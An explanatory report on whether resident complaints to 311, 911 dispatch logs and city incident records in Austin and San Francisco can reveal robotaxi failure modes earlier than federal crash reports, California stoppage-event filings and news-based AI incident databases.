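# Resident complaints and municipal service data as early warning for deployed autonomous systems

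## Complaints, city service records and the failures they might reveal

Driverless taxis, delivery robots and other autonomous systems now work on public streets, and when one causes a problem, a resident or city employee often reports it to the city. Many North American cities take such reports through 311, a phone line, website or app for non-emergency problems. Municipal service data are the records a city or school district makes while doing its work, including 311 requests, 911 calls, dispatch logs, parking tickets and camera footage. Many of the reports concern events that hurt nobody, but they may still reveal a repeatable fault, possibly before it appears in a formal incident database (a register with set criteria for entry, such as the US government's collection of crash reports).

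On 5 August 2023, a woman in Austin, Texas, called 311 about Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. She had seen 22 Cruise cars near the University of Texas campus in the early evening. At one point they took up all three lanes on one side of the road. One stopped completely in the middle lane for no reason she could see, and traffic stayed heavy for quite some time. She said this happened on either West 15th Street or Martin Luther King Jr. Street.

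An engineer at Cruise could have learned a fair amount from that call. The caller gave a date, a rough hour, two possible streets and a lane, which was enough to search the company's driving records for a car that had stopped there and check what its software was doing. An engineer anywhere else could have learned little, because the caller gave no vehicle number and didn't say how long the stop lasted. She also could not have known why the car stopped, and there may have been a good reason, such as a pedestrian she couldn't see. The large number of cars is perhaps the better clue, since it points to how the company spread its fleet over the city rather than to a fault in one vehicle.

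Six weeks later, late on a Saturday night, about 20 Cruise cars jammed San Gabriel Street, near the same campus. Some strayed onto the oncoming side, and two ended up facing each other, The Drive reported. Cruise said a detour had sent more cars than expected down a route they seldom took, and that staff could not reroute them fast enough, according to The Motor Report's *Autonomous cars cause gridlock in yet another US city*. As early as 15 July, someone had phoned city staff to complain that Cruise cars tended to bunch and block the way out of the Moody Center, the university's arena. Austin had two reports of bunching before the jam that made the news. It is harder to tell whether all three events had one cause, because the callers described what they saw from the street, where a routing problem and a stalled car can look much the same.

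### 311, 911 and the machines residents meet

The City of Austin's page *Autonomous Vehicles* tells residents to call 911 if a driverless car is creating a dangerous situation and to take other concerns to 311. A 911 call brings police, firefighters or an ambulance, while a 311 request joins a queue at the responsible department. Near misses tend to be reported to 311, alongside complaints about noise, because the emergency is over once the collision has been avoided. One man called Austin's 311 to report that a Cruise car had nearly hit him as he crossed Congress Avenue on 4 August 2023. The agent first read out an explanation that the cars were legal, but he still wanted to complain. Other callers that year objected to blocked traffic, and one resident asked on the 311 app whether the cars were surveilling the neighbourhood, according to the Austin Monitor (2023). City staff do not validate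 the reports they receive.

Most of the evidence concerns robotaxis. A robotaxi is a taxi with an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human driver. In 2023 Cruise was the only company running cars in Austin with nobody at the wheel. The Austin Chronicle's *Feds Investigating Cruise’s Autonomous Vehicles Amid Safety Concerns* (2023) counted 125 of them there. Bent (2023), in *South Central Austin Edition*, reported that Cruise halted its service nationwide that October, two days after California suspended its permits. The city now lists Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as deployed, and Volkswagen's ADMT and Avride as still testing.

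Alphabet's Waymo is by far the largest US operator. It has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 300 in Austin, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Nationwide it has about 4,500 cars, and through June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A fleet of that size will give residents more to report even if each car makes mistakes less often. In new cities, the cars also encounter situations they aren't prepared for, a problem that *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) linked to the expansion.

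Robotaxis routinely need remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the software when it cannot decide how to proceed. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Waymo presumably has a record of each, so a resident who reports a stalled car is seldom telling the company about a stall it had missed. But she can describe what happened around the car, such as a bus that could not get past. A bystander may also be the only one to notice a problem that the software does not detect.

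### Events, failure modes, hazards and harms

The everyday word "incident" covers several things. An event is a single occurrence at one place and time. A failure mode is a repeatable way a system goes wrong. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and harm is the injury, death or damage itself.

A flood in 2026 gives an example of each. The event occurred on 20 April, when a Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. The failure mode was that, on faster roads, Waymo's cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that could be impassable. Waymo described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The hazard was loss of control in the water. No passenger was harmed, because the car was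 empty.

One failure mode can have several causes. In a later filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo disclosed that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributed this to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A road worker would see the same thing in each case, but correcting only one cause would not prevent all the incursions.

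Driverless cars can also endanger people who never see them, such as those waiting for a fire engine. On 20 and 24 September 2023, driverless cars hindered Austin fire engines, and the incident reports class both events as near misses, according to Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023). City files also include collisions. One resident reported that a Cruise car hit his while merging in front of him on 18 September, then left without stopping (The Texas Tribune, 2023).

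The number of complaints does not show how many incidents occurred or how many cars were involved. Several people may complain about one car, and one woman who saw 22 cars made a single call. The 43 complaints therefore do not support the Austin Chronicle's conclusion that about a third of Cruise's 125 cars had generated a complaint.

### Why one car's mistake concerns the whole fleet

One human driver may misjudge a flooded road that others would judge well, but a robotaxi company has, in effect, the same driver in every car. After the single event of 20 April, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. It had also recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by its cars (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). Waymo applied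 the same reasoning in November 2026, when it paused freeway rides in every market it serves after California cited two Bay Area incidents and barred it from the state's freeways (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026).

An event too small to matter where it happened can still expose a fault that matters elsewhere. At 3 a.m. on 6 August 2023, an Austin fire crew was dealing with a collision at 15th Street and Lavaca. A Cruise car named Drums pulled up behind the fire engine, although the lane beside it was open, and blocked both eastbound lanes of 15th Street while the lights changed a couple of times. The firefighter who wrote it up was thankful that there was no traffic to hold up at that hour. But the software that stopped Drums was also driving Cruise's other cars, at busier times and on streets where a stopped car might hold up an ambulance.

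The argument is weaker across companies because each writes its own software, so a fault in a Cruise car does not prove that a Waymo has the same one. But their cars face the same situations. In August 2023 an Austin police officer wrote that Cruise cars did not follow officers' hand signals and that this happened almost nightly around the campus. Another officer had to stand within two feet of a car to keep it from advancing. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes this recall and another. The complaints about Cruise could not have shown that Waymo's software had this fault, but they could have prompted any company building a robotaxi to test for it.

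Complaints also become weaker evidence as they age, because an update may remove the reported fault or introduce a new one. Even a recall does not prove that a failure mode is gone. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones. It filed a software recall and resumed the rides in late July, but its cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo told the regulator that none involved a collision or an injury. Reports that keep arriving after a repair are therefore useful as a check on whether it worked.

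### Four dates and lead time

Four dates matter in the history of a failure mode: when it first occurs, when someone first records it, when someone recognises a pattern, and when someone acts. In the flood case, the last three almost coincide. Waymo's car drove into the water on 20 April. The same day, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive, and on 24 April its safety board decided on a recall. A 311 call could not have led to a faster response. The date of the first occurrence is less certain, because other cars may have driven into high water earlier without anyone recording it.

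The dates are further apart for the Cruise cars near the university. The first known record is the phone call of 15 July 2023, nine weeks before the jam on San Gabriel Street. It is harder to date when the pattern was recognized. The July caller already described a tendency, so at least one person had noticed a pattern by then. But that complaint reached city staff by phone and the August one came through 311, so someone had to compare the two before the city could see the pattern. Cruise shut down its whole service in October, so we can't know when it would have dealt with the bunching.

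Lead time is how much earlier one source reveals a failure mode than another, and it depends on which dates one compares. Suppose residents first report a fault to 311 on day 10, and it first enters a crash database on day 100. The city's record is 90 days earlier. But if a city analyst notices the pattern on day 130, and a federal investigator with a few well-documented crashes notices it on day 115, the city recognizes the fault 15 days later than the investigator does. Even an early record gives nobody a reason to act until someone recognizes the pattern.

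Early warnings are easier to spot in hindsight. Someone who starts from a known failure and searches backwards will often find an early complaint that fits, and will measure a long lead time from it. But in the summer of 2023, the complaints about bunching were mixed in with complaints about noise, privacy and cars that circled the same street until two in the morning, and nobody could yet know which would matter.

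### Two claims to test

The case for using complaints as early warning depends on two claims: that complaints and other municipal service data reveal failure modes earlier than formal incident databases do, and that those failure modes matter because they can lead to harm or cause serious obstruction. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a downtown resident's complaint in July 2023 that Cruise cars were loud at night reached the city promptly but pointed to no danger, while a serious fault might draw no complaints until the first crash.

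By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles on surface streets, against 0.21 for human drivers. In Austin they had no such crashes in 21 million miles. Serious injuries there have therefore revealed no faults so far, which is a good reason to look at smaller events. But most of what residents complain about may never hurt anyone. In the California data that Hubbard analysed, Waymo's collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, while its mileage rose 18% and complaints also increased.

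## What formal incident databases record

A complaint is early only in comparison with another record. For robotaxis in the United States, the obvious comparison is the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA under its 2021 Standing General Order (SGO). California collects additional data through two state agencies, and two international databases collect AI failures of all kinds, mostly from news reports. A complaint can come before these records only when a database's rules exclude an event or allow it to be reported later.

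### Crashes reported to NHTSA

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, defines an event as a crash only if a vehicle hits another road user or property and damage, injury or death results or is alleged. A robotaxi can be involved in a crash without hitting anything. For example, if it brakes suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a parked van, the robotaxi is involved as long as someone alleges that its braking contributed. Under this definition, a passenger who bangs her head when the robotaxi brakes hard has not been in a crash, and neither has a pedestrian who jumps out of its way.

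The driving system must also have been on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The company then has five days to report if any of the following happened:

- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag went off
- a vehicle needed towing.

Companies must include less serious crashes in a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month, if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. They must also include crashes with less damage if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved, or if it hit another vehicle or an object. The main crashes left out are therefore minor ones in which someone else hits the robotaxi.

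State officials objected to that omission. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argue that a car that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may be defective even if the other driver caused the crash, and that patterns of minor failures can be early signs of a systemic one. The association described the rule as narrower than it is by treating the $1,000 test and the question of who hit whom as joint conditions, when either is enough, but this mistake doesn't undermine its main point. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) replies that, after reviewing thousands of reports, the agency considers fender benders less likely to give it something to act on. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies, and left the order unchanged.

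The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is separately working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. These requirements might bring some harmless misbehaviour under federal rules, but they would not by themselves create a record of it.

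A company's deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day it receives notice, which can come from the car's own data, a newspaper or a member of the public. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the account, so a resident's complaint can trigger a federal report. In September 2023, an Austin man said a Cruise car had hit his car and driven away. Telling Cruise would have given the company notice, but telling 311 would have done so only if the city passed the complaint on.

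Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days because its staff often took several days to follow up and most companies contacted it immediately about notable crashes, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Monthly reports arrive between 15 and about 45 days after the company learns of a crash. These delays are short, so a complaint about a crash can't come long before the company's report. Complaints could give much earlier warning only by recording events that are not crashes.

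Some of those events are serious. Waymo says none of its closed-lane incidents in the weeks before California's freeway ban involved a collision or an injury, so the company would have had nothing to report under the SGO.

### Uses and limits of the crash data

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. They include the company and car model, and describe the road, the object the car hit, and what happened before and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies may ask the agency to withhold the narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. The agency also removes the day of each crash, leaving only the month and year. This makes lead time harder to measure, because a 311 call on 10 March could have come before or after a crash dated only "March".

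Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the files alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it did not design the order to compare companies. Until June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash, however minor, so a lower count since then may result entirely from the narrower reporting rule.

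Still, the SGO has advantages that complaint lines lack. A company that fails to report, or reports falsely, risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order names every company it covers (106 in 2026), and its definition of a crash has hardly changed since 2021. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of ADS crashes a year, roughly half under the five-day rule. The agency's older early-warning reports come in quarterly, cover only some deaths and injuries, and don't identify which vehicles had automation.

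Researchers can also get the missing mileage elsewhere. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) combined crashes from the SGO files with mileage from Waymo and the Federal Highway Administration. Human crash figures come from police reports, and people don't report every minor crash to the police. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read the SGO narratives and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% qualified, even with the doubtful cases included, so most crashes that companies report under the SGO are minor.

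On that basis, driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Researchers couldn't calculate these figures from 311 calls, because nobody knows what share of events residents report. But the method depends on people reading every narrative, and Teoh and colleagues warn that this can't continue as the fleets grow.

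### California's motor vehicle department

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars in the state. While testing, it must file form OL-316 within 10 days of any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. The form covers the location and road conditions in detail and includes a narrative.

For years that duty ended when the company moved from testing to commercial service. It then had to file only the SR-1, the ordinary form for any vehicle in California, which is required after a collision that causes an injury, a death or more than $1,000 of damage. The SR-1 has no narrative. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the difference between the testing and commercial requirements. The DMV's record of a company's collisions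 therefore became less complete when the company began to carry paying passengers. Federal reports supplied much of the missing information, since the SGO applies to both testing and commercial service.

The California DMV changed its rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls this the most significant update since the department first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018. Manufacturers must now report more about collisions, mileage, hard braking, system failures and immobilized vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Hard braking and immobilization matter most for early warning because both can happen without a collision. Mileage is also useful because it lets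 the DMV convert counts into rates.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California who see an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also ask for information about risky behaviour. In 2023, an Austin officer wrote that Cruise cars ignored hand signals almost nightly, which a Californian officer could now probably report in a formal notice. But an officer has to be there to see the violation, and residents can't issue notices themselves.

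### Stoppage events

The California Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry passengers. It adopted Decision 24-11-002 on 7 November 2024 in response to robotaxis that had blocked traffic, obstructed light rail and impeded firefighters and other first responders. Before the decision, companies sent the Commission quarterly totals of collisions, citations and complaints, but no details about cars that had stopped where they shouldn't.

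The parties disagreed over which stops to count. Commission staff proposed counting every "minimal risk condition", the low-risk state, usually a stop, that a driverless car falls back to when its system fails. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox replied that this is a safety feature the DMV requires and that many such stops are harmless. They wanted to report only stops where someone had to retrieve the car. San Francisco thought a report of every call for remote assistance could be helpful.

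The Commission chose a definition in between, which it called a stoppage event. A stoppage event occurs when a car stops, cannot proceed without outside help, and stays there for a minimum time. Outside help may mean that a remote employee gives the car advice or that a firefighter drives it. After two minutes, the company must report the event individually, while stops of 30 seconds or more go into monthly fleet-wide figures. Timing starts when the car stops, even if it first stopped for a red light.

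The individual reports are far more precise than a typical 311 call. They include the vehicle's identification number, its coordinates, and when the stop began and ended. The company must state whether the car blocked a public transit vehicle, a bike lane, a crosswalk or first responders on an emergency call. If someone had to go to the car, the report includes when that person set out and arrived. The minimum required fields do not include how many people were on a blocked bus or what its driver tried to do, so that information would still have to come from the driver.

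The definition of a stoppage event also excludes cases where a car hesitates for three minutes and then leaves unaided, or drives past a stopped school bus. The rule applies to passenger service, so it doesn't cover delivery robots. The company judges whether its car could have proceeded without help.

From January to March 2025, companies reported every stop of at least two minutes, whether or not the car needed help. The full definition applied from April, so the change in definition alone could explain a drop in reported stops between the first and second quarters.

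These reports are also slow, because companies file them quarterly, a month after the quarter ends. A stop on 1 January need not be reported to the Commission until 1 May, the same deadline as for a stop on 31 March. San Francisco had asked for monthly data, but the companies said that would be too much work. A resident can report a stopped car to 311 while it is still there, so the city may have a record months before the state does, though the company will usually have known within seconds.

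The same decision requires companies to list each citation, collision and complaint separately, with its time and place. The California Public Utilities Commission believes these details may provide leading indicators of more serious incidents. It gives lane blocking as one example of a complaint type. One formal database therefore includes complaints, though presumably only those that reach the company. The Commission did not decide how much of the data companies may keep confidential.

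### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Anyone can submit an incident, editors decide whether it qualifies, and the evidence is mostly news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find news stories about AI incidents and hazards and group those about the same event. Both have broader criteria than the SGO, since a near miss can qualify, and both cover machines that the SGO largely excludes, such as sidewalk delivery robots.

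But neither can compel a company to report, so an event usually has to interest a journalist before it is recorded. The Cruise jam on San Gabriel Street did, but the July phone call about bunching gave a reporter no single event to write about. Journalists may also lose interest once stalled robotaxis become familiar in a city, so the number of entries can fall while the cars stall as often as before.

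Editors can add an old incident to these databases under the date it happened, which makes it look as if the database recorded the incident sooner than it did. Measuring lead time therefore requires the date of entry. Database entries also aren't always independent of resident complaints. Austin's local press wrote about complaints residents had made to the city, and an entry based on such an article must come later than the complaints.

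### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

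The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither date will much affect robotaxis, because motor vehicles fall largely under the EU's separate law on vehicle approval.

### A robotaxi in front of a bus

Suppose that on 12 January a robotaxi in San Francisco, empty but available for hire, stops in front of a city bus. Its software sends a request for help, but remote advice fails to get the car moving, and after ten minutes an employee arrives and drives it away. The car touches nothing and nobody is hurt.

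| Record | Would the event appear? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal SGO | No | Never |
| DMV collision forms | No | Never |
| DMV rules of 2026 | Probably, as an immobilization; also in a notice if an officer saw a violation | The company has 72 hours to answer a notice |
| Public Utilities Commission | Yes, as a stoppage event that blocked a transit vehicle | By 1 May |
| AI Incident Database | Only if someone submits it and editors see a near harm | Usually after press coverage |
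| OECD monitor | Only if the press covers it | After press coverage |
| EU AI Act | No, even in Europe | Never |

Small changes to the scenario change the answers. If a driver pulls out from behind the bus and scrapes a parked car, the company must report the crash under the SGO, provided someone alleges that the robotaxi contributed and the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. If the robotaxi recovers by itself after nine minutes, the delay does not count as a stoppage event, even though the bus passengers have waited almost as long.

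Where an incident happens matters even more. California's reporting rules apply only within the state, so the same ten-minute incident in Austin would enter these databases only through press coverage. A 311 call or the bus driver's report might be the only public record of it.

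## How an event on the street becomes a city record

A San Franciscan whose bus is stuck behind a robotaxi can report it on the city's 311 web form for driverless cars. According to the City of San Francisco's *Report autonomous vehicle feedback and incidents*, she should describe when and where it happened, what and who was involved, and which company the car belongs to. If she doesn't know the company, she can describe the car or give its licence plate. She can attach photos or video, and she gets a tracking number to follow her case online. The city promises to collect and review the reports for its dealings with the companies and their regulators, but it doesn't promise a response time.

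The city's instructions don't mention how long the car was stopped, although a company must individually report to the state any stoppage of two minutes or more. They also direct people to call 911 if the incident is still in progress. So the same stalled car may end up in the 911 records if a resident phones from the bus, or in the 311 records if she fills in the form at home.

### Dispatchers, firefighters and transit controllers

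When a robotaxi blocks an emergency crew, San Francisco's 911 dispatchers phone the company's hotline for first responders. They can also message the companies to keep their cars out of an area. On 8 June 2025 they had to call Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state. Dispatch records are precise about time but weaker on what the car did, because the dispatcher isn't there to see it.

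Firefighters who find a driverless car in their way have to deal with it before they can report it. A crew may try to direct the car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, a firefighter may have to drive it away. In 2023 San Francisco's crews began to document these encounters, under orders to give plenty of detail. One report came back with the note "Writer admonished for sparse details", according to The Frisc. Another described a Waymo that stopped on narrow Julian Avenue and blocked a fire vehicle on its way to a medical emergency. The crew had to back up and go around the block, which added four minutes to the trip. A resident watching from the pavement could have reported the blockage but probably wouldn't have known how long it delayed the crew.

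Bus and tram drivers report blocked routes to SFMTA's Transportation Management Center. Its staff first flagged complaints about robotaxis as "unplanned stops". After an influx of these complaints in 2024, the agency created a separate category, "Driverless Car Incidents". The magazine Fast Company obtained the centre's data and found that its calls to Waymo to resolve these incidents have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, according to *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). The new category lets an analyst find the cases without reading every unplanned stop. It also makes 2024 hard to compare with earlier years, because staff may log more incidents once they have a label for them.

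These records stay in separate systems until someone merges them. SFMTA did so after a power cut stranded Waymos around the city in December 2025. It combined 311 and 911 calls with reports from fire department leaders and transit drivers, left out complaints without a specific location, and counted several calls about one event as a single incident. Counting each call separately could make one conspicuous car look like three. But SFMTA points out that several calls may also mean the event lasted a long time. Discarding the duplicates would therefore lose a clue to how serious it was, so it would be better to count the incident once and record the number of calls.

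SFMTA had used broader criteria in 2023, when it counted 877 incidents. The agency learned of many second-hand through social media, and of others from city employees and a few residents who contacted it.

### Austin's log and dashboard

In Austin, residents report a robotaxi to 311 under the general option "Non-Emergency Vehicle Issues". Transportation department staff then have to pick out the complaints about driverless cars and combine them with reports from other departments.

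Austin began logging reports about autonomous vehicles in July 2023. By 1 September, residents' comments had increased along with the number of cars, according to a city memo described in *Austin grapples with arrival of autonomous vehicles* (Hernandez, 2023). A version of the log from that summer has four columns: who made the report, the date, how it arrived and what the person said. It includes 311 requests, phone calls, emails to council members, and reports from police officers and fire crews. It has no column for the place, the company or the type of fault, so anyone who wanted to count blocked lanes had to read every entry. The dates are also inconsistent. One woman's complaint is listed under 1 August, but the cars had driven down her street on the evening of 26 July, a six-day gap that could affect a measurement of lead time.

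The City of Austin now publishes its incidents on a dashboard, which staff update every Monday except on holidays. The city says it leaves out incidents that people posted only on social media. In March 2026, a video of a Waymo blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting spread widely online. Under this rule, the video alone would not have put the event on the dashboard.

By December 2024 the log held 73 reports. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* attributed 31 of them to fire and police officials, and the rest to residents or other city employees. The city classified nearly 30% as near misses. Cruise accounted for 53 reports and Waymo for 19. Axios' figures suggest that complaints had slowed, although Axios wrote that they hadn't since the cars arrived. The city had received 40 reports by the autumn of 2023 and only 33 more over the next 14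 months or so, during most of which Cruise was off the road.

The total then rose much faster, reaching 230 by early March 2026 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The Austin Chronicle reported 248 that spring. Dallas Observer's *AI, take the wheel* reported that only 31 of the incidents had occurred in 2026 as of mid-May, so well over 100 must date from 2025, when Waymo opened its Austin service to Uber riders. Dallas had no such public record, although Waymo had been carrying passengers there since February.

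The dashboard seems to be a poor record of collisions. In 2024 the city recorded two involving a self-driving car, while The Texas Tribune found "fewer than two dozen" in the federal data. The federal files are a better starting point for learning about crashes in Austin.

When an incident poses a risk to public safety, Austin's staff report it to the company involved. Waymo told Axios that it was aware of every incident sent to the city, but this doesn't show whether it learned of them from its cars or from city staff. In August 2023 a fire captain complained to Cruise that it didn't respond promptly, according to Axios, although Cruise did partly restrict its cars' routes past one fire station after fire officials asked. Residents can also contact the companies directly, but the city's page lists only a press address for Tesla.

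### Complaints to state and federal agencies

A 311 report doesn't automatically reach a regulator, but a resident can also file it with the California DMV or NHTSA.

On the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Incident Form*, people may enter "unknown" in any required field they can't complete. They may also stay anonymous, but the department warns that it may then be unable to contact them or investigate further. These options make it easy to complain, but they also mean that some vague complaints can't be clarified. The department's *Report an Autonomous Vehicle Incident or Safety Concern* directs people to NHTSA's Automated Vehicle Complaint Form and telephone hotline.

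NHTSA designed its older complaint system for people reporting defects in their own vehicles. A sample from the 2010s, NHTSA's *Safety Complaint Portable Form*, has spaces for the make, model, year and 17-character vehicle identification number. A pedestrian nearly hit by a robotaxi is unlikely to know the identification number. First responders, including 911 staff, have a separate form that covers automated vehicles and can be filled in anonymously on a phone, according to the National Volunteer Fire Council's *Help Improve Vehicle Safety with New NHTSA Reporting Form*.

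The federal route has two advantages over 311. NHTSA posts every complaint on its website, and its technical experts read each one. If they see a possible safety problem, they assess how severe the hazard is, how likely it is to occur and how many vehicles it affects, and the agency may then open an investigation, according to NHTSA. Investigators may also contact the person for more information, but in 2023 NHTSA told one complainant that it could not respond to everyone because of the volume of complaints and its limited resources.

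### Four entries from Austin

Engineers need to know when and where something happened, which car was involved and what it did. These four reports to the city differ widely in how much of this information they include.

| Report | Time | Place | Car | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's email to a council member, 1 August 2023 | "Yesterday" | Not given | A driverless Cruise | It turned right across three lanes |
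| Fire crew, 23 August 2023 | Unknown, as nobody saw it | 1212 West Avenue | A Cruise shuttle with no steering wheel | It left the road, crossed the pavement and some grass, and knocked a hole in a small electrical building |
| Firefighter, 2 September 2023 | 15:52 | San Gabriel Street, at a stop sign | A Cruise named Orzo | It overtook a waiting fire engine, had no room to pull in, and blocked oncoming traffic |
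| Police, 19 October 2024 | Date only | Riverside Drive and Interstate 35 | A Waymo | It failed to yield to two officers |

The report on Orzo is the most useful. The firefighter filmed the car and titled the video with the car's name, what looks like its licence plate, and the date and time to the minute. An engineer at Cruise could have used these details to find the car's data and compare them with the video. The firefighter also ruled out some explanations by noting that the fire engine had not stalled and had no warning lights on. Perhaps the software mistook a fire engine waiting its turn for a parked one, but only Cruise could have checked.

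The email is nearly useless to anyone outside Cruise. The company might have found the turn by searching a day's driving data, but the city could not identify the street or the car.

The West Avenue report includes a rare clue to the state of the software. Cruise's staff told the firefighters that the shuttle had been in "Recovery Mode" before it veered off the road. An engineer would know from this where to start looking, but not why the shuttle steered into a building. Cruise also had to report crashes of this kind to NHTSA, so the city's report is mainly useful as a second account.

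In the fourth case, the police wrote that both officers were in uniform, with emergency lights and sirens on. Another Waymo ignored police direction the same day and drove past security near a football game. Waymo told Axios that its cars can stop when officers use appropriate hand signals. About two years later, it recalled cars that failed to stay stopped for such signals. Before counting those two years as lead time, an engineer would need to know whether the cars in 2024 never stopped or stopped and then moved off, which can't be determined from the officers' words.

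None of the four reports includes the software version, the sensor data or the cause. A witness can't see any of these, and a city analyst can't work out much more from even the best description. The company has the software version and the sensor data. According to SFMTA, San Francisco can't even compare its own reports with the detailed stoppage reports that Waymo files with the state, because Waymo claims those are confidential. Without the software version, an analyst also can't easily tell whether similar complaints in March and June describe one lasting fault or two different faults separated by an update.

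### How details get lost

Staff can lose useful detail by choosing a broad category. Nearly a third of the incidents on Austin's dashboard are labelled "safety issue", according to the Dallas Observer. That label could fit a car that speeds past pedestrians or one that stalls on a crossing, and these would interest different engineers. Other categories, such as blocking traffic or failing to stop for a school bus, describe what the car did.

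Austin has had little trouble identifying the operators in its reports. Cruise and Waymo accounted for all but one of the 73 reports up to December 2024. But three companies are now deployed there, so a complaint that mentions only "a driverless car" no longer identifies the operator.

City staff in Austin don't validate the reports, so an analyst has to separate what people saw from what they concluded. During a music festival in 2024, a resident complained that a speeding Waymo "never slowed as it passed through the pedestrians", and added that Waymo's cars fail to evaluate unusual road conditions. Waymo could check the car's speed against its data, but the resident's explanation may be wrong even if the description of the car's driving is accurate. Some complaints may also concern good driving. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo driverless cars in Austin slammed with complaints*, one man said that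 Waymos stop for yellow lights when there is still time to cross, which a traffic engineer might approve of.

Many events are never written down. During the December 2025 power cut, San Francisco's transit controllers mentioned more blocked vehicles aloud than they entered in the records, because they were busy keeping the service running. So the records are likely to be least complete when many cars fail at once, which is also when a city would most want to know what those cars did.

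### Residents and trained staff

Police and firefighters made 42% of the reports in Austin's log up to December 2024, although they are a tiny share of the people on the city's streets. They meet robotaxis at collisions, road closures and big events, where the software has to handle unusual situations. They can also report their own actions, such as signalling a car to stop, which a bystander may not have noticed.

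Staff meet the cars often enough to notice when a problem recurs. Austin's firefighters repeatedly reported that Cruise cars came too close to their engines, sometimes within inches, according to the Austin Monitor. On 2 September 2023, two of the cars pulled up nose to nose with a parked engine, one after the other, and had to reverse to get around it. The crew wrote that this had been happening a lot, which comes close to describing a failure mode rather than a single event. But at least five of the fire department's reports from that August and early September concern the same engine, Engine 2, and this may reflect one crew's diligence in reporting as much as where the cars caused the most trouble.

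Staff aren't neutral observers either. One Austin officer used an incident report to warn that someone was going to get hurt, "probably one of us". San Francisco's fire chief cited her department's reports when she argued in 2023 that robotaxis weren't ready. Crews who want their superiors to act have far more reason to write up a bad encounter than to mention a robotaxi that pulled over promptly.

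Residents are less precise, but they see streets where no officer is on duty. In July 2023 a family near the university reported more than 20 Cruise cars in 20 minutes on their small street. Each car may have been driving correctly, in which case a record of individual errors would not have shown the problem.

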